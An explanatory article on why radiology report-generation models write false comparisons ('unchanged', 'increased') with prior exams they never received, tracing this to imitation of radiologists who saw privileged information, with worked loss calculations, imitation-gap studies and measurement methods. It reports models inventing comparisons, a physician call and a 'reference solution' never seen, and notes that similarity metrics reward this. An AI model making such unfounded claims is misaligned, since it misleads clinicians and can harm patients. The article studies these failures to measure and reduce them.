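# Imitating report writers who saw information the model cannot see

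## How chest X-ray reports are written and what the model is given

In automated radiology report generation, a model takes an X-ray or other medical image and writes the report that a radiologist would otherwise write. Much of the work concerns the chest X-ray, the most common medical imaging study in the world. Developers collect images from hospital archives, together with the reports radiologists wrote about them, and train a model to reproduce each report from its image.

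These models write that a heart is "unchanged", or that fluid around a lung has increased, when they have been given a single image of the patient and nothing to compare it with. Researchers have described this fault for years, and clinicians who reviewed generated reports for *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) still found it. It comes from the training reports, whose writers had far more information than the model gets.

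### What the radiologist has at hand

A standard chest examination consists of two images of the standing patient, one frontal and one from the side. Staff may use a portable machine for critically ill patients. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography*, the referring doctor sends the patient's symptoms or relevant history with the request, and the radiologist compares the new images with any earlier chest examinations available.

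*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how radiologists worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They could read a short text on the patient's underlying condition, the earlier imaging and the reason for the examination. Voice-recognition software transcribed their reports while they read the images. Their workstations could show old and new images side by side, so a radiologist could dictate "unchanged" with both on the screen.

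Radiologists regard comparing new films with earlier ones as part of the job. Leonard Berlin's malpractice column *Comparing New Radiographs With Those Obtained Previously* cites a 1994 analysis that rated earlier films as valuable for reading the current ones in 89% of cases. Berlin advises radiologists to state in the report when earlier films are missing. Some do. For example, *MAIRA-1* (2023), a paper on a report-writing model, reproduces a real report with the words "No prior examinations for comparison".

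Some of the information in a report does not come from any image. For example, a radiologist who finds a collapsed lung or a badly misplaced tube will usually phone the treating doctor. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* recommends documenting such calls, preferably in the report or the patient's record, and lists the date, time and name of the person reached as examples of what to note.

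A finished report loosely follows a standard structure. The indication gives the reason for the examination. The comparison section lists the earlier examinations the radiologist consulted. The findings section describes what the images show, and the impression summarizes the findings as a conclusion or diagnosis.

Radiologists also make comparisons outside the comparison section. A comparison claim states that a finding is new, unchanged, better or worse than on a prior exam, meaning an earlier image or report of the same patient, and such claims appear throughout the findings and the impression. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one radiologist's impression that has only two items, both of them comparison claims. One begins "Worsened left basilar opacity" (a pale patch at the base of the left lung),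 and the other is "Mild improvement in pulmonary vascularity".

### What the model receives

The model is usually given one image and must write the findings or the impression without the indication, earlier films or any information from the ward. Kang and colleagues trained their baseline models this way. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on emergency patients in Seoul and also gave them a single frontal image without clinical information. Some newer systems accept more inputs, but the problem began with single-image training.

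Most of the research uses one public dataset, MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson and colleagues assembled from the Boston hospital's archive. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, all of whom had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. A study is one visit to the X-ray machine, with one report. The average patient has about three and a half studies, so the dataset contains many of the prior exams that its reports mention. A developer who trains on single images leaves those prior exams out of the model's input.

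MIMIC-CXR lacks other information that the radiologists saw. It has no CT scans and no chest films from before 2011. To protect patients' privacy, the team removed the segment of clinical information that the hospital's software had imported into each report. It also replaced names and dates with underscores, so some sentences describe a finding as "unchanged from" a blank.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, wanted to remove comparisons with prior exams from these reports before training. To find them, they read through the data by hand and concluded that all such references were variations on 18 keywords. At least one of these keywords appears in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. The most common is "change", which appears in 46.2% of reports, followed by "unchanged" (28.5%), "prior" (24.8%),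 "stable" (19.0%), "interval" (18.5%) and "previous" (15.0%).

The figure is approximate. "Change" often describes a finding without comparing it to an earlier film, as in "degenerative changes in the spine", which means wear. Ramesh and colleagues asked a physician which uses of the word counted. "Increased" is also ambiguous, since it can mean more than before or more than normal. The list also lacks the word "new", so the count would miss a report whose only comparison is "new left effusion". These errors seem roughly to cancel. *MAIRA-2* (2024), a paper on the successor to the MAIRA-1 model, used a language model to judge whether each report in the same dataset mentioned a comparison over time, and put the background rate at 75%.

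The three-in-four figure applies only to this hospital's reports, not to chest X-ray reports in general. In the Seoul study, Lim and colleagues excluded patients whose original reports contained comparison statements, which removed only 19 of 500 patients with fever or respiratory symptoms. Those X-rays were the first taken during an emergency visit, and the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words. A model trained on the Boston reports and used in Seoul will reproduce Boston's reporting habits.

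Ramesh and colleagues print a real MIMIC-CXR report next to sample outputs from three earlier systems. The report and the samples share phrasing, though they are not necessarily about the same patient.

| Writer | Comparison claims in the text | Did the writer have a prior exam? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Wires in the breastbone are unchanged; the opacity at the right lung base has increased; the heart is "slightly enlarged, unchanged from the prior radiograph" | Yes |
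| CXR-RePaiR | Severe enlargement of the heart "may have progressed" | No |
| R2Gen | The outlines of the heart and the central chest "are stable" | No |
| M² Trans | "Heart size remains mildly enlarged"; other contours "are unchanged" | No |

CXR-RePaiR searches a library of radiologists' reports for the text that best matches the image, rather than composing its own. Its phrase "may have progressed" was written by a radiologist about a different patient, for whom it was presumably reasonable.

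### The two parts of a comparison claim

Kang and colleagues quote a report line that reads "Moderate right pneumothorax, new from prior exam". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. Readers learn from this line that the writer has looked at an earlier exam, and that the air was absent then and is present now. If the line said "stable" instead of "new", it would mean that the pneumothorax had not changed.

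The two parts can fail separately. If the patient has never had an X-ray before, the first part is false and there is no change for the second to describe. If the patient has been in hospital for a week and has six earlier films, the first part is true, and the model may get the direction right by luck without having seen those films. A model can also have grounds for one part and not the other. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) gave Google's MedGemma-4B the current frontal image, along with the text of the comparison section where there was one. It supplied no earlier images because MedGemma's developers had built it for single images. A line such as "prior portable chest radiograph" shows that an earlier film exists but not what was on it.

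An invented comparison is a comparison claim from a model that received no prior exam, even if the claim happens to be correct. Lim and colleagues applied the same rule when they asked radiologists to mark as hallucination anything that a single frontal image could not support, including references to comparison studies or to the patient's history. One marked passage, from the MedVersa model, described communication with a physician that never took place. It evidently came from the same imitation of human reports that produces "unchanged."

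### Why it matters to patients

The most obvious harm is missing information. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, point out that "cardiac size is unchanged" leaves open whether the heart is enlarged. The treating doctor can look up the earlier report if a radiologist wrote the sentence, but there may be no earlier report if a model invented it. Ramesh and colleagues ran into the same problem when they had medical annotators edit reports for a test set. The annotators could not simply delete "heart size is stable" and had to write down the heart's actual state.

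A false "stable" can also delay treatment, since a shadow that has not grown worries a doctor less than one that has. Berlin describes a case in which a radiologist did not compare a new film with the old one. A 57-year-old woman with a cough had a chest X-ray, and the radiologist saw probable pneumonia in the left lung. Three months later the cough was back, and a second radiologist read the new film as pneumonia too, without fetching the first one from the hospital basement. Nine months after that she had lung cancer that had spread to the brain, and she died four months later. Her lawyers argued that anyone who compared the two films would have seen that the same density had grown and suspected a tumour. The insurer settled for $1.5 million. An invented "stable" is arguably worse than a missing comparison, because the next doctor will believe that somebody compared the films.

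A false "worse" or "new" in a report can instead lead to a CT scan or a change of treatment that the patient does not need. Lim and colleagues warn that false-positive findings in general may lead to further investigations, and a wrongly reported deterioration is one kind of false positive.

Radiologists can catch such errors, but doing so takes time. Banerjee and colleagues note that radiologists have to check and edit every invented reference, and that the current image alone is not enough to check it. A clearly written report can also contain serious errors. The radiologists in the Seoul study rated the language of Alibaba's Lingshu model as clear more often than that of the human reports (88.0% of ratings against 78.1%), yet they found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 43.0% of its ratings, against 13.9% for the human reports.

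This whole argument is based on how doctors use reports. The Seoul study did not track patient outcomes, and the malpractice case did not involve AI.

### The radiologist as demonstrator

In imitation learning, the demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the model imitates, in this case the radiologist. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the model learns to give the output that the demonstrator gave in the same situation. When the model writes reports, the target output is the text the radiologist wrote, called the reference report.

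The training data pair each report with an image, but the radiologist who wrote the report also had other information, so the model is not in the same situation. Information that the demonstrator could see and the imitator cannot is called privileged information. Here it includes the prior exam, which matters most, as well as the patient's chart and the conversation with the ward.

Training needs a measure of how far the model is from the target, and the standard one is log loss. The model works through the reference report one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the radiologist actually used. Kang and colleagues write the average over a report of T tokens as

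(1/T) Σ −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is everything the model received and yₜ is the token at position t.

Suppose the reference impression is the one that begins "Worsened left basilar opacity", and for simplicity treat "Worsened" as a single token. With natural logarithms, the penalty for that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.3 if one in ten, and 4.6 if one in a hundred. The radiologist may have chosen the word after looking at two films, while the model may have had only one, but the formula doesn't account for that difference.

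## Why imitation training produces claims about change

Log loss measures how well a model predicts the radiologist's words. When those words depend on an earlier film that the model can't see, it can still predict them to a limited extent by learning how often radiologists write "increased" or "unchanged" about similar images. Training pushes the model towards those frequencies. When it writes a report, it uses them to produce a statement about change in one patient.

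Kang and colleagues note that models trained without the earlier studies copy such phrases indiscriminately, even for patients with no imaging history. The mathematics of the training objective shows that neither a larger model nor a bigger archive would fix this.

### Averaging over what the radiologist saw

Let x be the image, z the prior exam and y the report, with z = "none" for patients who have no prior exam. The radiologist sees x and z and writes y with probability p(y|x,z). The model receives only x and assigns each possible report a probability q(y|x).

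Now take all the cases whose current images look the same to the model. Their histories differ, and p(z|x) is the share of them with history z. The model's average penalty over these cases is

Σ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z) [−log q(y|x)]

with one sum over histories and one over reports. The term in square brackets doesn't contain z, because the model has no z to use. We can therefore add up over the histories first, which leaves

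Σ p(y|x) [−log q(y|x)], where p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

The prior exam no longer appears in the objective. The model's expected penalty would be the same if the reports came from a writer who saw only the current image and picked phrases at random in the proportions p(y|x). By Gibbs' inequality, the penalty is smallest when q(y|x) equals p(y|x). The best possible model therefore averages over what radiologists who saw different histories would have written.

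This model still pays a penalty, equal to the entropy H(Y|X), which measures how unpredictable the report is to someone who has seen only the image. A model that also had the prior exam could get down to H(Y|X,Z). The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

The conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X) measures how much the prior exam Z would help a reader who already has the image X predict the report Y. It depends on the patients and the radiologists, not on the model, so more data or capacity can't reduce it. The remaining uncertainty about the report, H(Y|X,Z), comes from things like one radiologist preferring "stable" where another prefers "unchanged".

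A model can get below this floor on its training set by memorising. Each image comes with one report, so a large enough network could store which films go with "worsened", but that wouldn't help it with new patients.

The extra penalty I(Y;Z|X) is zero only if the report is independent of the prior exam given the image. That means that, for someone who has seen the current film, learning what was on the earlier one must not change the odds of any wording. "No pneumothorax" probably comes close to meeting this condition, since the radiologist can read it off the current film, but "unchanged" fails it badly. The prior exam can also affect the diagnosis, so some sentences without any comparison word fail too. For example, a radiologist who can see that a density has grown may write "suspicious for tumour" where a colleague without the old film would write "pneumonia".

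### A worked example

Suppose that many images show a moderate pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Of the radiologists who reported on these images, 80% had a prior exam. Among those, 30% wrote that the effusion had "increased", 50% that it was "unchanged" and 20% that it had "decreased". The other 20% of radiologists had no prior exam and made no comparison. These numbers are invented.

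The averaging formula gives the optimal model's probabilities. The probability of "increased" is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, and the others are calculated the same way. The table compares this model with one that nearly always avoids comparisons, giving 97% to "no comparison" and 1% to each of the other phrases. Penalties are in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so a phrase given a probability of one half has a penalty of one bit.

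| What the radiologist wrote | Share of reports | Penalty for the optimal model | Penalty for the model that avoids comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "increased" | 24% | 2.06 | 6.64 |
| "unchanged" | 40% | 1.32 | 6.64 |
| "decreased" | 16% | 2.64 | 6.64 |
| no comparison | 20% | 2.32 | 0.04 |
| Weighted average | | 1.91 | 5.32 |

The model that avoids comparisons does what we would want from a writer with one film, but its loss is almost three times as high, so training would move it steadily away from that policy. A compromise model that gave 50% to "no comparison" and divided the rest in the radiologists' proportions would have a loss of 2.19 bits, still worse than the optimum. A model that never made a comparison would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to phrases that radiologists did write.

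The 1.91 bits divide neatly between the two parts of a comparison claim. Knowing only whether the radiologist had a prior exam would save 0.72 bits. The remaining 1.19 bits concern the direction of change, and to save those the model would need to know what was on the earlier film. (This assumes that the films settle the radiologist's choice of phrase completely. In practice some of the 1.19 bits would be differences in style or judgement.)

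Log loss rewards a forecaster for reporting accurate probabilities, so it does not reward dishonesty in general. A probability of 24% for "increased" is an accurate forecast of what the radiologist wrote, but the doctor reads the output as a claim about the patient's chest.

Ramesh and colleagues mention a different explanation for factual errors in generated reports, which they credit to Miura and colleagues (2021). During training, the model continues the radiologist's text, but in use it continues its own, so it encounters situations that training didn't cover. This mismatch may well cause additional errors, but it isn't needed to explain invented comparisons, since a model that wrote only one phrase would still have learned the probabilities in the table.

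### Turning probabilities into a report

A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into text. One decoding method, sampling, draws each phrase at random according to its probability. In the example, a model that uses sampling invents a comparison in 80% of its reports. The other 20% contain no comparison because of the random draw, not because the model detected that it lacks a prior exam.

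Across many patients, a sampling model would write "increased", "unchanged" and "decreased" as often as the radiologists did, so an auditor who compared the totals would find nothing wrong. But the model's phrase would match the radiologist's in only 28% of individual reports (0.24² + 0.40² + 0.16² + 0.20²). The radiologists wrote "increased" for 24% of the patients for whom the model wrote "increased", and for 24% of those for whom it wrote "decreased". Among patients with similar images, the model's phrase therefore carries no information about what happened to the effusion.

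*PAST* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives an extreme example of this. The task is to write a string of all zeros or all ones. The teacher holds a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. The student flips a fair coin at each position. Averaged over the hidden bit, the teacher's choice at each position is also a fair coin flip, so the student already matches the average and training changes nothing. For strings of ten digits, the student succeeds once in 512 tries on average. Its loss at each position stays at log 2, or one bit, which is exactly the information it lacks.

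The other common option is greedy decoding, which chooses the likeliest continuation every time. Kang and colleagues used it so that others could reproduce their results. If the model treats each phrase in the effusion example as a single choice, it writes "unchanged" for every patient, because that phrase has the highest probability, 40%. It then matches the radiologist in 40% of cases, up from 28%, but it makes an invented comparison in every report. A developer who scores models only on agreement with the reference reports would see this as progress, even though the 24% of patients whose effusion has grown would all get a false "unchanged".

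With real text, the outcome also depends on whether radiologists use the same word for the same finding. If half of those who meant "unchanged" wrote "stable" instead, each of those two words would have a probability of 20%, and the greedy model would write "increased" every time, even though the patients were the same.

Counts from real reports suggest that greedy decoding will usually favour claims of no change. "Unchanged" and "stable" are among the most common keywords that Ramesh and colleagues counted in MIMIC-CXR. "Increased" appears in 11.0% of reports, "worse" in 7.5% and "decreased" in 4.4%. These counts can't replace the percentages in the example, because they cover whole reports and some uses of "increased" don't refer to an earlier film. But they follow the same order, with no change most common, then increase, then decrease.

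A full report involves many such choices, and each depends on the words the model has already written. The averaging argument applies at every step, with those words added to x. In the training data, however, the preceding words came from someone who had seen the earlier film, so after writing "unchanged", the model will treat its own word as evidence that a prior exam exists. This error is called self-delusion.

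### The imitation gap

Robotics researchers met this problem before it came up in radiology. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who shows a robot a movement that goes around an obstacle. If the robot's sensors don't pick up the obstacle, the robot learns the detour and will make it even when nothing is in the way. Similarly, a report-writing model learns to write "unchanged" without seeing what the radiologist was responding to.

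Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved the general result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020). In their setup, a student imitates a teacher. The teacher's policy, or rule for choosing actions, can depend on the full state of the world, while the student's can depend only on what the student observes. They show that a student trained with cross-entropy (log loss averaged over the teacher's choices) learns the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look the same to the student. If the state is the pair (x, z) and the observation is x, this average is the formula for p(y|x) above, and the proof takes the same steps. The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy that uses only its own observations, so the failure doesn't come from a weak network.

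Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns the "imitation gap". They use a small gridworld, the lighthouse, to illustrate the gap and how it can hurt the student's performance. An agent starts in the middle of a line of cells, and a goal lies at one end or the other with equal probability. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student can see only a few cells in each direction.

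From the middle of the line, the two possible worlds look identical to the student, but the teacher goes left in one and right in the other. The imitating student therefore learns to move left or right with equal probability at every step until one end comes into view. A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn back if the goal wasn't there. If the ends are ten cells from the start and the student can see one cell ahead, the teacher needs 10 steps, the sensible student averages 19, and the imitating student averages 91.

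Weihs and colleagues then trained real agents on a two-dimensional version. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see, trained each pairing 25 times by behavioural cloning, and tested every trained student on 200 episodes. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but performance dropped sharply when the teacher saw even slightly further. The widest differences in sight did not always give the worst results. Weihs and colleagues attributed this to changes during training in which states a student visits.

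Another of their examples is closer to the effusion case. An agent faces four doors. The first has a combination lock and gives a reward of 1 if the agent enters the code. One of the other three, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two each give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −0.67. The locked door would be a better choice for an agent without the teacher's knowledge, but the teacher never opens it. In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59, worse than the 0 from reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, without a teacher.

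In the lighthouse example, the student can walk to where the missing information is. A report-writing model can't fetch the earlier film, so the best it can do is describe the current one and leave out the comparison. The demonstrator rarely has reason to choose that option, just as it rarely has reason to choose the locked door.

### Recent evidence from language models

In 2026, researchers found the same gap in on-policy self-distillation, a method for training language models to reason. The same model acts as teacher and student. Both read the problem, but only the teacher also reads a reference solution. The student writes an attempt, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

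Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the loss in this method has two parts. One measures the distance between the student and the averaged teacher. The other is the mutual information between the next token and the reference solution, and no change to the student can reduce it. In their experiments, the distance between student and teacher dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its starting value. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell.

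The trained model also began to cite a reference solution it had never received. On a statistics problem, it wrote that "the reference solution says" the answer was no, and that this contradicted its own calculation. Such references became more frequent over 100 steps of training. This closely resembles a radiology model writing "unchanged from the prior radiograph" when it has not seen a prior radiograph.

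Yang and colleagues attribute the growing leakage to noise in the training updates. Each update pulls the student towards the teacher's response to one particular solution. These pulls cancel out on average, but Yang and colleagues argue that they don't fully cancel over a real training run and gradually teach the model false associations between problems and solutions. This may explain why performance got worse. The student would arguably learn to mention a reference solution even without this noise. Every teacher had a solution in its prompt, so averaging doesn't remove the habit of mentioning one, even though the contents of the solutions vary.

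Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) reach the same formula in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* and add that the best student is at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average. In the effusion example, each radiologist may be sure of the right word, while the model that averages over them has 1.91 bits of uncertainty.

They also measured where the gap occurs. They cut off the student's attempts at math problems partway through and let either the teacher or the student finish. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time on attempts that had originally failed, and the student 37%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The privileged information helped much more on the attempts that had failed, much as a radiologist needs a prior exam to write "unchanged" but hardly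 needs one to write "no pneumothorax".

With a model of 4 billion parameters, the teacher's advantage on the failed attempts shrank from 40 percentage points to 17. A mathematics problem largely determines its own answer, so a stronger student can work out more of what the teacher was given. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, attributes the harm to the nature of the privileged information and says that copying works when the student can recover what the teacher knew from its own input. A chest X-ray may show traces of the past, such as wires from an old operation, but it doesn't show how much fluid there was a week earlier, so a larger model would lack that information too.

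*MAIRA-2* tests the averaging account more directly. A version of the model trained without prior exams or the comparison section mentioned comparisons at close to the 75% background rate in the human reports, as expected.

### The sentence missing from the demonstrations

A model given only one film should be able to report that it has no earlier image. Imitation could teach it to do so only if radiologists often wrote this when they lacked an earlier film, and they seldom lack one. Those who do may say so, as Berlin recommends, but the natural place for the remark is the comparison section.

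Developers usually leave the comparison section out of the training target. The MAIRA-2 team trained their model to write only the findings section and treated the comparison section as a separate input. Kang and colleagues also separated it from the findings and impression that their models learn to write. They quote a report that describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" but names the earlier film only in its comparison section. Training a model on only the image and the findings keeps the claim that the pneumothorax is new but removes the line that identifies the earlier film.

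Even when a remark about missing films stays in the target text, it is the wrong remark for the model to learn. "No prior examinations" usually means that the patient has none on file, whereas the model has only not been shown any, and an earlier film may well exist. By the MAIRA-2 team's count, 64.2% of the MIMIC-CXR samples they trained on have an earlier study in the dataset, so a model trained on single images would be wrong most of the time if it wrote "no prior examinations" in every report. It would need to write that it had not seen any earlier images. A radiologist with the hospital archive on the screen almost never has reason to write that, so log loss pushes the probability of such a sentence towards zero.

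Weihs and colleagues built a task that isolates this difficulty. An agent has to cross a dark grid with walls in it and sees nothing until it uses a light switch. The teacher knows the map and walks the shortest path whether the light is on or off, so it never touches the switch. The student gets perfect directions for every step but no hint that it should turn on the light. With the light on from the start, the imitating students scored 0.96 out of 1. In the dark they scored 0.11, although using the switch once would have lit the grid for the rest of the episode. When the obstacles were lava, which ends the episode on contact, they scored 0.88 with the light on and 0 in the dark, even though the dark grid was smaller.

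## How often models invent comparisons, and how this is measured

Published rates of invented comparisons range from well under 1% of reports to 92%, but some of these figures include other kinds of invention. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the studies count, though the models also differ.

Invented comparisons are easy to count in principle. If a model was given no prior exam, the checker only has to recognise which sentences in its reports make a comparison, and doesn't need the X-ray or a diagnosis. Researchers have used word searches, trained classifiers, large language models and radiologists to identify these sentences.

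### Keyword lists

The easiest method is to search for words that suggest a comparison. Banerjee and colleagues worked with radiologists on a list of 43 word fragments, among them "unchanged", "interval", "compar" and "worse", and counted the sentences in each generated report that contained at least one. To check the list, they had a radiologist or a radiology resident read 165 reports, which five versions of a model had written for 33 studies, and count the lines that referred to a prior exam.

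The two counts agreed for 135 of the 165 reports. In the other 30, the list counted too many lines in 22 and too few in 8. On average, it found 0.76 references per report, about a fifth more than the 0.63 the readers found.

Much of the excess comes from the list itself. It includes "lower", "more", "less" and "develop", and it matches parts of words, so "right lower lobe" and "nonetheless" would both count as comparisons.

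Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RA-RRG*, ran into a similar problem with the 18 keywords that Ramesh and colleagues had compiled. The RA-RRG system builds reports from short phrases that a language model extracted from radiologists' reports, under instructions to leave comparisons out. Sixteen of the keywords each appeared in fewer than 1% of the system's reports, but "increased" appeared in 19.1%. About a third of those uses were in the phrase "increased interstitial marking". The phrase means that the fine lines in the lung look denser than normal, which a radiologist can see on a single film.

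A short list of search terms can miss comparisons. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) found references to prior exams in 43.0% of its model's reports. Its pattern search apparently looked only for "prior" and "compar", so it would miss "the heart is unchanged".

Counts of single words are even less reliable, because models overuse certain phrases. Park and colleagues also tested a version of their system that retrieved whole sentences from radiologists' reports. It used "unchanged" in 73.5% of its reports and "stable" in 2.5%, compared with 28.5% and 19.0% of the radiologists' reports in MIMIC-CXR. Always choosing the best-matching sentence seems to have made the system use the same wording for most comparisons, much as greedy decoding does. Counting only "stable" would therefore make it look as if this version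 rarely made comparisons.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

A language model can judge a whole sentence in context, which should help with words like "increased". Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RG4*, asked Llama3-70B, a general language model from Meta, whether reports contained any of four kinds of content that a single frontal image can't supply:

- a comparison with an earlier X-ray
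- an earlier procedure or another type of scan
- a description of what the side view shows
- a conversation with another doctor

The instructions needed some care. Llama3 often overlooked "stable", so the team told it explicitly that the word implies an earlier report.

Llama3 took two minutes to classify 200 reports. To speed this up, the team used Llama3's answers on 45,000 reports to train DiscBERT, a much smaller classifier that does the same work in about a second. They tested both, along with a keyword search, on 200 reports that doctors had labelled. Recall is the share of real cases that a method finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real.

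| Method | Comparisons: precision | Comparisons: recall | Earlier procedures: precision | Earlier procedures: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 90.5% | 99.3% | 88.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 97.4% | 96.7% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| DiscBERT | 97.4% | 97.4% | 93.9% | 79.3% |

The keyword search scores nearly as well as the other methods on comparisons, but the test makes it look better than it is. Its precision and recall imply that about 150 of the 200 reports contained a comparison, and that it wrongly flagged about 16 of the other 50 or so. DiscBERT wrongly flagged about four. Wrongly flagging a third of comparison-free reports has little effect on the score when three-quarters of all reports contain comparisons, but it would greatly inflate the measured rate for a model that seldom makes them.

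Doctors wrote all 200 of these reports, so the test doesn't measure how well DiscBERT works on text written by a model. Banerjee and colleagues ran a smaller check, but they used generated reports.

Different measures can also disagree about the same text. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured references to the past in impressions that a model called BiomedGPT wrote from single images. They used a classifier from Ramesh and colleagues that estimates the probability that a report refers to the past. They also calculated the share of words in cue phrases such as "no change", and the number of sentences per report with such a phrase.

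The classifier's average barely changed between MIMIC-CXR and a dataset from Stanford, going from 0.24 to 0.22. The share of cue words rose almost twentyfold, from 0.8% to 15.8%, while the number of sentences with a cue fell from 0.22 to 0.18 per report. It is hard to see how both cue-word figures could be right. The paper also gives a cue-word share of zero for a sample report containing "has increased since", "stable" and "chronic", all of which include cues from its own list. The classifier's figures are probably safer to use.

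### What DiscBERT found in earlier models

Wang and colleagues developed DiscBERT while building a report-writing model, LLM-RG4, but the measurements they made with it may be their largest contribution here. They had six earlier open models write the findings section from single frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, and recorded how many reports contained any of the four kinds of unsupported content.

DiscBERT flagged 91.7% of reports from R2GenGPT, 89.6% from PromptMRG, 87.5% from CvT2DistilGPT2, 77.9% from R2Gen, 69.5% from R2GenCMN and 54.9% from CheXagent. It also flagged 88.5% of the radiologists' own reports on the same images. The first three models were within about three percentage points of the human rate, as expected from the averaging argument for a model that imitates its training reports well.

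The figure for LLM-RG4 was 1.5%. Its developers had first rewritten the training reports to match the information the model would receive. DiscBERT picked out reports with unsupported content and Llama3 rewrote them, for up to three rounds. The team discarded any rewrite that changed which diseases a separate program detected in the report. They kept comparisons when the model would receive an earlier report.

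The model's design seems to matter much less than this rewriting. The team retrained an older model, CXRMate, on the same rewritten reports, and DiscBERT flagged only 1.0% of its output for single images. In the same test, DiscBERT flagged 73.7% of the output from RadFM, a larger model that the team did not retrain.

The 1.5% is probably a little too favourable, because DiscBERT was used both to select the training text and to grade the result. Any phrasing it can't recognise would have stayed in the training reports and been missed again when LLM-RG4 reproduced it. This is a minor problem for comparisons, since DiscBERT detects 97.4% of them, but it misses about a fifth of references to earlier procedures.

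The high figures also count reports that mention a side view or a phone call, so they aren't rates of invented comparisons alone. The paper doesn't break the models' figures down by type, but comparisons probably make up most of the total. In the 200 hand-labelled reports, DiscBERT found comparisons in 77%, earlier procedures in 29%, side views in 25% and conversations in 20%.

### How scoring can reward invention

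Most studies score a generated report by its similarity to the reference report, so a model can score higher by making comparisons when the radiologist did. Suppose the reference contains "Heart size is unchanged". A model that writes the same sentence matches all four words, while one that writes "Heart size is normal" matches three, even though a reader of one film could know only the second.

Wang and colleagues scored the models once against the original reports and once against the cleaned versions. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

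| Score | References | R2GenGPT | LLM-RG4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | original | 0.396 | 0.377 |
| BLEU-1 | cleaned | 0.401 | 0.498 |
| BLEU-4 | original | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| BLEU-4 | cleaned | 0.118 | 0.203 |
| ROUGE-L | original | 0.273 | 0.318 |
| ROUGE-L | cleaned | 0.277 | 0.387 |

R2GenGPT scores higher than LLM-RG4 on BLEU-1 against the original references, although DiscBERT flagged 92% of R2GenGPT's reports. Against the cleaned references, LLM-RG4 scores much higher on BLEU-1. LLM-RG4 leads on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L with both sets of references, but by much less with the original ones. A developer who looked only at BLEU-1 and the original references would have wrongly chosen R2GenGPT.

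R2GenGPT's scores hardly change, so the reversal comes from the jump in LLM-RG4's scores. Some of that jump must come from style, because Llama3 rewrote both LLM-RG4's training reports and the cleaned references. The other five models are a fairer test because none of them was trained on the rewritten text. CheXagent (0.189 to 0.265) and R2GenCMN (0.349 to 0.385), which had the least flagged content, gained the most on BLEU-1 from the switch to cleaned references, while PromptMRG fell from 0.381 to 0.326. Length may explain part of this, because BLEU penalises reports shorter than the reference and cleaning presumably shortens the references.

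Scores that focus on medical content are less affected, but they are still affected. Banerjee and colleagues used RadGraph-F1, which measures overlap in findings, to compare their original model with versions they had trained to avoid comparisons. When scored against the original reports, the original model got 0.2005 and one of these versions got 0.1937. When scored against reports from which GPT-4 had removed comparisons, the original model got 0.1924 and the same version got 0.1932. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test was also weak, because GPT-4's edits left about 1,700 of the 4,700 lines with comparisons in place, by the team's keyword count.

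Other features of the references affect scores too. *Reporting Practice Matters* rewrote references in different styles without changing their medical meaning, then rescored nine models. On MIMIC-CXR, condensing the normal findings moved CheXOne from third place to first on a widely used score. The study did not test comparisons separately. Its models received only the current exam, yet one of its sample references includes "Stable left mid lung granuloma" (a small, usually harmless nodule). To match that line fully, a model would have to guess that the nodule had not changed.

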